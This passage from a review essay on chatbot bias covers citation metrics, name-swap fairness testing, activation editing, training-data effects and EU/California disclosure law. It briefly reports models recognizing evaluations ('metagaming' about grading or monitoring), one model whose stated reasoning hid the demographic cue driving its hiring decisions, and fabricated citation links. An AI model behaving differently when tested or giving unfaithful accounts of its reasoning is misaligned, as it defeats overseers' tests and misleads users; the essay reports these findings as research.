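Both teams also recognized that their training could reward selective quotation. Raters saw only the evidence the model had chosen, so a model could get high ratings by choosing whatever looked most convincing. Nakano and colleagues suggest training models to look for evidence against a claim as well as for it.

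### Citations in current products

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reported on ten commercial systems in April 2026. By then, all the major providers offered web search and a "deep research" mode, which searches and reads in several rounds before writing a long report with citations in the text. On one set of research questions, the ordinary search modes gave between 3 and 24 links per question, OpenAI's deep research gave 41, and Google's gave 113, which is more than most people will check.

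These products broadly follow the retrieve-first approach, but outsiders can't see all the details. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified Misguidance* that it is unclear how the search system and the model divide the work of choosing sources. Rao and colleagues could not tell whether a product restricts its links to pages the model has opened. If it doesn't, the model may write a plausible web address that never existed, and every system they tested did this at least occasionally.

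Software can catch many of these fabricated references. Rao and colleagues' 83-line program requests each address and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If there is a copy, the page has probably gone offline, and if there isn't, the model probably made up the address. A chatbot can run the program on its own draft and replace the bad links. But the program only checks that a page exists, so somebody still has to read the page to find out what it says.

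### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well an answer's citations support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

**citation recall** = fully supported statements / all statements that need a source

**citation precision** = citations that support their statement / all citations

A statement counts as fully supported if a reader could put "according to the cited pages" in front of it and agree. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the benefits of cycling in five sentences, with six citations:

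| Statement | What the cited pages say | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling strengthens the legs. | One page says so. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is easier on the knees than running. | One page says so; another is about bicycle repair. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It improves heart health and lowers cholesterol. | One page covers the heart, another covers cholesterol. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
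| It halves the risk of diabetes. | One page says the risk falls but gives no figure. | No | 0 of 1 |
| It improves sleep. | No citation | No | None |

Three of the five statements are fully supported, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support their statements, so precision is 4/6, or 67%.

The third and fourth rows show how Liu, Zhang and Liang treat partial support. Neither page in the third row supports the whole sentence, but the two together do, so both count. The page in the fourth row supports only part of its sentence, and no other page supports the rest, so it doesn't count.

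Either measure alone is easy to game. A chatbot that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. One that cited a single sentence correctly and left the other four without a source would have 100% precision but only 20% recall. Researchers often combine the two measures using their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67), or 63%.

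Recall also depends on which statements need a source. Liu, Zhang and Liang include every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Huang and Chang would exempt common knowledge, such as that the Earth goes around the Sun, and they worry that too many references would make the important ones hard to notice. The stricter rule seems better for an audit, since the auditor doesn't have to decide what counts as common knowledge, but it could make a chatbot's answers tedious to read. Under either rule, a sentence containing three claims counts only once, so one unsupported detail makes the whole sentence fail.

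### Support, faithfulness and suitability

Recall and precision both measure **citation support**, or whether the cited page supports the sentence. They don't show whether the model used the page to produce its answer, which is called **citation faithfulness**. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that receives a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may take the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and cite the document because it matches. The reader sees the same sentence and link in both cases.

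Wallat and colleagues investigated a model's citations by changing the documents. They took short phrases from its cited answers, added them to other documents without any relevant context, and asked the questions again. If the model now cited one of the altered documents, it had probably just matched the words in its answer to those in the document. Even a model built to answer from documents produced such citations.

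An unfaithful citation does no harm to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, because the cited page still confirms the answer. It matters more to a developer investigating why a chatbot gave biased advice, because it points to the wrong cause. It may also leave the author whose work shaped the answer without credit. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be so complex that a quick check for support may miss a misreading.

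**Source suitability** means that the kind of source is credible for the question. In an example from Seo and colleagues, one chatbot answers a medical question from a government health agency's page and another from a personal wellness blog. Both pages may support the answer, and both models may really have used them, but the blog is a poor basis for medical advice, though it might be fine for a question about cooking.

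Seo and colleagues therefore score each combination of subject and type of publication from 1 to 5, and treat a score of 1 or 2 as a failure. This method can score hundreds of thousands of citations, but it grades the type of source instead of the page. A careful blog post by a cardiologist could get a low score and a badly designed study a high one. A list of approved sources would have similar problems. Menick and colleagues rejected the idea because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and no list could cover every question.

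A citation can pass all three tests and still be part of a biased answer. An answer about red wine might cite five sound medical papers on its benefits, all of which the model read and reported accurately. The answer's recall and precision could both be 100%. Readers would notice the slant only if they already knew about the papers on the risks, because the citations give no sign of them.

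## The case for testing and correcting the model's behaviour

A tester can find out whether a chatbot answers people differently by asking it the same question many times under different names. A reader can't learn this by checking the citations in one answer. Supporters of the rival view think developers should run such tests routinely and retrain or edit the model until any bias they find goes away, whatever was in the training data.

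Supporters of testing argue that a hiring chatbot harms an applicant by rejecting them unfairly, not by having learned from a prejudiced web page. The pretraining text is also only one influence on that decision, since post-training and the system prompt can both change it. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) states that "Creating our models takes more than data". Testing works even when the data are secret or too large to read, and it measures the behaviour people care about. A datasheet might show that a dataset contains little African American English, but somebody would still have to test the chatbot to learn whether it treats speakers of the dialect worse.

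### Swapping the user's name

Most hiring audits ask how a model treats a person it is judging. Eloundou and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, instead applied the counterfactual test at OpenAI to how a chatbot treats its own user. The method goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers take a request and give the user different names, which suggest different genders or races.
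2. The chatbot answers each version.
3. A second language model compares the answers and rates whether the differences reflect a harmful stereotype. It also describes in words how the answers to each group differ.
4. Human raters judge answers independently, as a check on the second model.

The third step matters most because two fairytales will differ even if the same person asks for both, so counting differences would prove little. If Brian's heroes keep slaying dragons while Ashley's keep waiting in towers, a rater can recognize that pattern as a stereotype. Using a model as the rater also protects users' privacy and allows far more comparisons than people could read.

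The study covered six OpenAI models and millions of interactions, with 66 tasks in nine domains, two genders and four races. Human ratings agreed with the model's. Reinforcement learning in post-training significantly reduced the biases. This is good evidence for testing and correcting a model's behaviour, because post-training changes that behaviour without changing the pretraining data. However, the result applies only to OpenAI's models and to stereotypes that another model can recognize.

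OpenAI still uses a smaller version of this test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. The user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, and GPT-4o rates the answers. Because the prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, OpenAI reports

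expected bias in ordinary use = bias on the difficult prompts / 10

A 4% gap on the test would therefore appear as 0.4%. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as, or slightly better than, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking.

### Telling a model to be fair

Once a test has found a bias, the simplest correction is an instruction in the prompt. Earlier studies had found that telling a model to ignore race and gender was often enough. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) first confirmed this under simple conditions. Models received résumés that differed only in cues of race or gender, along with one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a basic reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement about fairness in hiring. The race and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

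They then made the prompts more realistic by naming a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and adding its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the prompts still included the anti-bias instructions. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points in the simple test to 11. These gaps all favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

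It was hard to predict which prompts would produce racial gaps. With Meta's description included, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it left the gaps about the same size.

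Employers would not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations either. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

In 2026, Hoffstedde and colleagues also had little success when they told models scoring Japanese résumés to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The instruction lowered the advantage for female names by only 0.025 points on the ten-point scale, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one wording, so a better one may exist, but *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that two prompt-based corrections failed in hiring.

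Hiding the name did work in the Japanese study, but it could hardly have failed, because the male and female versions of each résumé were identical without names. It also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests when a placeholder marking private information replaced the name.

The colleges named on real résumés can also hint at race. Karvonen and Marks added a line about membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. Models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige and region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

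### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks's own correction changes what happens inside the model. Each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space. For example, moving the point one way makes the model treat the text as more about a man, and moving it the other way makes the model treat it as more about a woman.

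The edit, called affine concept editing, works as follows for race, and in the same way for gender:

1. **Find the averages.** The researchers run the model on invented scenarios about White people and Black people, and average the activations for each group.
2. **Find the direction.** They subtract one average from the other. They also divide each number by how much it usually varies, so that a few very variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1. Call this direction *u*.
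3. **Find the midpoint.** They measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, and take the point halfway between. Call this *b*.
4. **Move every activation to the midpoint.** While the model reads a real résumé, the program replaces each activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the White average is at 3 and the Black average is at 1, so the midpoint is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 0.9 would both move to 2. Their positions in all other directions stay the same, so the model can still use the rest of the résumé. The program makes this change for every token in every layer.

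The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also reduced the bias from college affiliations, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios. This second reduction is the best evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges.

Setting the position along the direction to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting it to zero had damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

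An employer who uses GPT-4o over the internet can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open models, for two races and two genders, and mostly without detailed job descriptions. The edit is also harder to use in a general-purpose assistant than in a hiring tool. The assistant sometimes needs information about a user's gender, so its developer could not safely leave the edit on for every conversation.

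Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a more selective edit in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*. They first look for words, such as "nurturing", that make a model confident about a person's gender when the text doesn't reveal it. They then calculate how much each number entering the model's last layer contributes to that confidence, and hold the largest contributors at a constant value. They report less bias in three models with little loss of performance. Their method also avoids adding instructions to the prompt, which can make long conversations slower and more expensive.

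### Biases that nobody tests for

Bender and colleagues object that testers must know in advance which groups to test for. This objection applies to most hiring audits, which have tested for bias by race and gender. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also tested for bias by age. The researchers had ten open models, each in versions from before and after post-training, choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date so that the candidate seemed either under 35 or over 45.

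Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience fit the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. In the Allen Institute's Olmo model, both changes came mainly from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who had checked only race and gender could have recorded an improvement and missed the new age bias.

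Testing one model at a time can also miss the effects of many employers using similar models. Bone and colleagues measured systemic exclusion, which occurs when an applicant is rejected everywhere. The rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterward, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups. Much of the rise probably came from the models agreeing about who was qualified, but Bone and colleagues attribute the inequality between groups mainly to age.

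Supporters of testing can reply that a test found the age bias, and that the final run took only about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. A record of the pretraining text would have been little help with a bias that grew during fine-tuning. Testers can also look beyond a list of known stereotypes, as Eloundou and colleagues did by having a model describe differences between answers. These are good replies, but they don't fully answer the objection, because Eloundou and colleagues still had to choose which groups to compare, and OpenAI's routine version of their test compares only male and female names.

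### Models that learn the test

A developer who keeps using the same test, and keeps whichever changes raise the score, may end up with a model that has improved on the test but not much elsewhere, even without any cheating. OpenAI's 600 prompts have a related weakness. OpenAI picked them because GPT-4o-mini did badly on them, so a different model might do better just because it has different weak spots. Dividing by ten also assumes that the prompts are equally hard for every model.

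Models can also recognize tests, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the Implicit Association Test. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that, on a set of alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored, more often than GPT-5.5. Those tests did not measure social bias, but a model that can recognize them may well recognize bias tests too.

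One solution is to test models on ordinary conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the last reply and automatically labeled the results to look for prohibited content and deception. GPT-5.6 Sol showed very little metagaming under similar conditions. A developer could add name swaps to OpenAI's method to test for bias. Outside testers can also write new prompts and keep them private.

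### Overcorrection

Gao and colleagues suspected that overcorrection caused the reversed hiring gap, but they did not follow any model through post-training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) did, and found that post-training made models more likely to assume a worker was female across occupations. The pretrained model's stereotyped differences between occupations remained, so post-training seems to have offset the bias without removing it.

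The usual reply is that the same tests can detect an overcorrection if testers look for gaps in both directions. Developers can then adjust the training, and the near-zero gap in OpenAI's 2026 model suggests this is possible. Karvonen and Marks's edit also carries less risk of overshooting, since it moves both groups to the same point instead of pushing one up. But a developer who watches only the average gap could still miss a pattern like the one in the occupational study, where the average and the stereotype behaved differently.

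### Developers who mark their own work

Eloundou and colleagues used conversations that OpenAI holds privately, so outsiders can't repeat the full study. In OpenAI's routine test, the company writes the prompts, supplies the model that rates the answers and decides which results to publish. The figures may still be right, and the human ratings are a useful check, but a regulator would not normally let a company be the only judge of its own product.

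A strong argument for testing is that anyone with access to a chatbot can try to disprove a company's false claims about its behavior, whereas an outsider can't check a datasheet without the data. However, outsiders usually can't find out where a closed model's bias came from. Bone and colleagues could compare models before and after post-training only because the developers had released both versions.

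### What this view concedes

Supporters of testing can accept that training data matter. Yahia and colleagues found that in three families of open models, stereotypes depended on largely the same parts of the model before and after post-training. Correcting a model's answers may therefore leave much of the underlying cause in place. A good record of the data could help testers decide where to look and explain what they find, especially if it covers the fine-tuning data as well as the pretraining text.

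*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends disclosing information about a system's context and supply chain, and testing the system under different designs and inputs. It avoids setting one numerical standard, such as the four-fifths rule, because nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model. People who favor testing can accept this approach and still insist that the tests should decide whether a chatbot is fit to use.

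Supporters of testing also have to concede that citations are useful. A chatbot that gives Ashley and Brian the same wrong dose of a drug would pass a name-swapping test because it has treated them equally, and checking the dose requires a reliable source. But supporters see a citation as another part of the output, so they think developers should test whether the links support the answer and train the model to do better when they don't.

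## Whether training data predicts a chatbot's biases

The case for documentation depends on whether readers can predict a chatbot's behavior from a description of its training data. The most direct way to check this is to train the same model on different text and compare the results. Pretraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

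### Changing the text and measuring the model

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues tested whether the political slant of training data predicts a model's political leaning. They continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each of six similarly sized collections of left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. They then scored the models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that rates social and economic views from −10 to 10. Left-wing text generally moved a model left, and right-wing text moved it right. In the most striking case, left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer or on more text did not push the models to the extremes.

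Feng and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. The version previously trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 at detecting hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the version previously trained on right-wing Reddit posts. On hate speech against White people, the right-wing version scored slightly higher, at 86.9 to 86.2. These gaps are small and some may be due to chance, but the detectors differed only in their earlier training text. The researchers had already removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, so ordinary political writing was enough to produce the pattern.

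*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering out toxic text may make a model produce less abuse but also make it worse at recognizing abuse. According to a later summary in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), such filtering also lowered performance on most kinds of question answering. The datasheet entry "we removed toxic text" could therefore describe a chatbot that is politer but worse at moderating content. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of the pretraining data but did not eliminate them.

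The models in both 2023 studies are now old. In November 2026, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of one billion parameters each, which differed only in their pretraining data. The bias score was the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model preferred the stereotype, so 50% means no preference. On one test, a model trained only on the Dolma collection scored 61.0%, and a model trained only on DCLM-Baseline scored 61.9%. Models trained on mixtures with a quarter or a half of DCLM-Baseline scored between the two, but a model trained on a mixture with three quarters scored higher than either, at 63.5%.

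The effects of other changes to the data were just as hard to predict. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked in the top 10% raised the bias score on a second test by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

Some of this is probably noise. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller models trained on identical data from different random starting points. The overall scores had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. No description of the data could have predicted that difference, because the data were the same.

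A broader pattern did hold. For each sentence pair, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly the relevant words went together in the pretraining text, using a standard formula:

association of *a* and *b* = log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

The association between "Italy" and "lazy" is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. The models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when the text associated it more strongly with the group. This correlation was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps and held for most types of bias.

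*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate and Slaughter, 2025) found a similar link in models that match images with captions. It compared 131 models trained on 26 datasets. The models also differed in design and size, so the comparison is less controlled than an experiment that changes only the data.

### Toxic text that made correction easier

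Li and colleagues asked what happens to toxicity once post-training is included. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo, each on the same amount of text from C4, the filtered web collection. They added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

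Before any correction, the result was what most people would expect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average toxicity of the model's output rose from 41.4 with no 4chan text to 49.5 when 4chan made up 10%. After post-training, however, the models that had seen some 4chan text were less toxic than the one that had seen none:

| Share of 4chan text in pretraining | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after preference training |
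|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning made little difference, but after preference training, the model whose training data included 10% 4chan text scored 11 points lower on toxicity than the model with none. The benefit was smaller at 20%.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some of the directions that represent concepts must overlap. A model trained on few examples of abuse may represent it along a direction that it also uses for other concepts, so pushing the model away from abuse disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the model can form a more distinct concept of abuse, which is easier to suppress. In a toy model, a rare pattern overlapped less with others as the researchers added more examples of it.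 In the OLMo models, simple classifiers identified toxic text from the activations slightly more accurately when pretraining had included 4chan.

The practical lesson is limited because the models were small, their training data included about 20 billion tokens of clean text, the toxicity scores came from an automatic classifier, and a polite sentence can still contain a stereotype. But the experiment is a serious problem for simple forecasts. Someone who read that a tenth of the training text came from 4chan would expect a more toxic chatbot, and that forecast held for the pretrained model but not after preference training.

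### Neither sufficient nor necessary

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, because other decisions developers make during training can also affect bias. For example, if 90 of 100 training examples come from one group and 10 from another, a developer can give both groups equal weight by counting each of the ten examples nine times, even though the dataset is still lopsided. A good description of data processing would mention reweighting done while preparing the data, but Shen and colleagues note that no disclosure rule currently covers reweighting done through the training algorithm.

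Evidence on gender and jobs gives fairly good support to the claim that representative data are not *necessary*. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma for 220 occupations and found that only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were rarer in the text than in the workforce. The OLMo model pretrained on Dolma reproduced this imbalance and slightly amplified it. In its output, the gender split for an occupation was on average 35 percentage points away from even. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 21 points away, although the pretraining text had not changed.

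The correction worked less well on the stereotype itself. After preference training, the model overrepresented women in most occupations, but traditionally male jobs still had relatively fewer women than other jobs. A developer could therefore get a more balanced average from unrepresentative data and still have a model that associates construction work with men.

Evidence from classifiers, which sort cases into categories rather than write text, also supports the claim. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed disadvantaged groups entirely from the training data of seven datasets, then tested the classifiers on people from every group. They measured the gap between groups in how often the classifier correctly gave someone a favorable result. In most cases, removing a group barely changed the gap. In an employment dataset, the gap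 was 5 percentage points whether or not the training data included the disadvantaged ethnic group.

But this result may not extend to language. An employment dataset has the same columns for everyone, so what a classifier learns about one group can apply to another. A chatbot trained on no text in a dialect has much less information to generalize from. Representative text may matter more for whether a chatbot understands people than for what it assumes about them, and the shortage of African American English in C4 is mainly a problem for understanding.

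The claim that representative data are not *sufficient* is easier to defend. In the same experiments, Ceccon and colleagues kept every group in the data but mislabeled some members of the disadvantaged group. In one dataset, the classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the gap between men and women was 8 points with the original data. Relabeling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners raised the gap to 21 points, the same as leaving out women entirely. Relabeling all the high-earning women raised it to 55 points. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a label is a rater's preference, so recruiting a representative set of users would not help much if the raters marked down one group's way of speaking.

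*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* tests whether training data predicts bias in a chatbot. It examines the 2.1 million examples used for the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3, a later version of the model. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the fifteen occupations in the study were mostly male. Neither count explains why, when the model wrote about a worker of unstated gender, fine-tuning made the odds that the worker was a woman 2.31 times as high. For an occupation that the pretrained model split evenly, that would mean about 70% women. By the end of post-training, the odds were 3.14 times as high as in the pretrained model, which would mean about 76%.

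"Representative" is also ambiguous. A dataset that accurately represented American carpenters would contain very few women, and a model trained on it might treat every carpenter as a man. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women would avoid this but would not represent the trade. Readers can learn from documentation which option the developer chose, but they can't use it to determine which was right.

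Training data could still help predict a chatbot's biases even if both halves of Shen and colleagues' claim are correct. Smoking is neither sufficient nor necessary for lung cancer, but a doctor who knows that a patient smokes can better predict whether the patient will develop it. The usefulness of documentation depends on how much the data improve the prediction, and that depends partly on which data the developer documents.

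### Documenting post-training data

Supporters of documentation can reply that if post-training makes a chatbot's behavior depart from its pretraining text, developers should document the post-training data too. That task is also more manageable, because there is much less post-training data than pretraining text.

Evidence on political slant gives some support to this reply. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues used language models to classify about 1.4 million documents from six training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining data and by 6.3 to one in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. This fits the earlier finding that post-training adds to chatbots' political slant.

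The researchers then compared the positions in the data with those of the models on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. For each issue, they scored a dataset as

stance = (documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)

The models' positions came from their answers to 239 statements from European voting guides, with 2,160 answers per statement. These positions closely matched the training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

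That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only eight issues. The four pretraining datasets also correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's positions would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. The pretrained OLMo 3 leaned the same way as the finished versions, so the correlation can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Ceron and colleagues say that it does not establish a cause. They want developers to document the data's composition so that people can trace a model's behavior to it, but they don't recommend making the data politically balanced.

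Simple counts may also miss the effect of preference training, which depends on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Thaler and colleagues found that male words outnumbered female ones in both sets of answers used for OLMo, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). The finished model overrepresented women, which is consistent with this difference, but a reader of a datasheet that reported only the total would expect training to have pushed the model toward men. Thaler and colleagues suggest the difference as a possible explanation, but they did not test it by retraining the model with different preferences.

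Adding data from a neglected group may not change a model's attitude toward it either. *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce hidden bias against African American English by including it in preference training. The researchers trained a model on 74,806 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into the dialect. The bias barely changed, although training on the dialect alone moved the model's associations slightly more than training on a mixture. Machine-translated dialect may be a poor substitute for language from real speakers, but a datasheet listing 74,806 examples in African American English would have given readers the impression that the bias had been addressed.

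### Traces beneath corrected behavior

That attempt failed, which supports another reply from advocates of documentation. They argue that a record of the pretraining text remains useful even when the chatbot passes its tests, because the old associations may still be there.

Yahia and colleagues looked for these associations by transferring activations between a pretrained model and its post-trained version. They first added noise to the word for a group, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activation at one point in the model and measured how much of the preference returned:

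share restored = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

A value of 1 means the whole preference came back. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well in the post-trained model as that model's own activations did, and the reverse was also true. In all three model families, gender stereotypes were the strongest on average, followed by those about professions and then race, both before and after post-training. Post-training changed their strength somewhat. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

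This is good evidence that the associations survive in small models, but weaker evidence about harm, because the experiment measured the probability of prepared sentences, and a chatbot could retain an association that never affects its answers. Further training increases the risk. Li and colleagues cite research in which preference training bypassed the parts of a model that produced toxic text without removing them, and other research in which later fine-tuning accidentally undid safety training. A company that adapts a chatbot for its own use could therefore bring back a bias that the original developer had corrected.

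### Existence, direction and size

The easiest prediction to make from training data is that some kind of bias exists. If a dataset refers to engineers mostly as men, or contains almost no text in a dialect, readers have good reason to check how the model handles gender or that dialect. The correlations between word associations and stereotypes support using documentation this way, though it will produce some false alarms.

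The direction of a bias is harder to predict. In the studies of politics, gender and toxicity, the pretraining text predicted the biases of pretrained models fairly well. After post-training, it still predicted political bias well, but not toxicity or the overall balance of men and women. It may also fail to predict hiring bias after post-training, since newer models often favor the groups that an older one disfavored. A record that covered only pretraining could lead a developer to correct a bias that had already reversed, and make the new one worse.

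The size of a bias is the hardest thing to predict from training data. In Yahia and colleagues' experiments, the results for mixed datasets were not averages of the results for their components, and identical data could produce quite different scores for a particular stereotype. An auditor who needs to know whether a hiring gap is one point or ten still has to test the chatbot.

Better measurements might narrow this gap. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", which records how well each group is represented, whether labels appear to be biased against it, and how easily a program can guess someone's group from other information. The last item matters because biased labels did more damage when the group was easy to guess. In their case study, the profile helped predict the risk of discrimination, but only for classifiers with a defined task and a fixed set of labels. A developer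 could adapt the idea to a chatbot by measuring whether raters give lower marks to the same answer when it is written in a different dialect. That would be a better guide to the likely bias than the number of examples in that dialect.

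## Whether developers disclose training data and whether disclosure changes anything

Outsiders can use a record of the training data only if the developer publishes it. Until recently, disclosure was voluntary, and most companies published little. The European Union has required developers to publish a summary of the data behind a model since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026.

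### What the two laws require

The European disclosure duty comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act and applies to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, which covers the models behind all the leading chatbots.

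Developers fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, but how much they have to reveal depends on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, they name each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- For web pages they scraped themselves, they describe the kinds of site and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer.
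- For data licensed from rightsholders, they say only whether they have any and whether it is text, images, audio or video.
- For user data, they say whether they train on it and describe the services it came from.
- For synthetic data, which another model generated, they name or describe that model.

Developers also report how much text they used, but only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one developer in it could have used ten thousand times as much text as another.

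Preventing discrimination is one of the Commission's stated aims. It hopes that companies building products on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the data are and correct for any problems. But the template requires little of the information they would need. Developers have to describe the demographic makeup of the data only if the information is relevant, practicable to provide and readily available. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources, even though changing the mix changed the bias scores of small models. They must describe how they removed illegal text, but not how they selected text to make the model more capable. A developer that scraped the web and then applied C4's blocklist, which disproportionately removed text in African American English, might never have to mention the blocklist.

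The template also covers little of post-training. Human ratings come under "other sources", which developers describe in their own words, and no field covers who the raters were or what instructions they followed. The disclosure duty doesn't extend to documents that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, although the Commission accepts that these may significantly influence the answer.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has no template. Developers must write a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers at least twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, the collection dates and any copyrighted or personal material. They must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. A blocklist like C4's should therefore appear in the summary, though a developer might reduce it to a phrase such as "quality filtering".

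| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duty began | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Older models | Summary due by August 2, 2027 | Covered if released since January 1, 2022 |
| Format | Fixed template | The developer's own |
| Filtering | Steps taken against illegal content | Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself; up to $2,500 per violation under another law |

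The penalties differ even more than the questions do. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of €300 million. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, so the state's attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which sets the $2,500 penalty.

Legislators weakened AB 2013 before passing it. According to Shen and colleagues, a legislative committee saw disclosure as a way to reduce bias and false answers. The California Labor Federation, which worried about software that evaluates workers, wanted the law to address prejudice in the training data. Opponents objected that the bill was vague and would expose trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges in place of exact numbers of data points.

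### What companies have published

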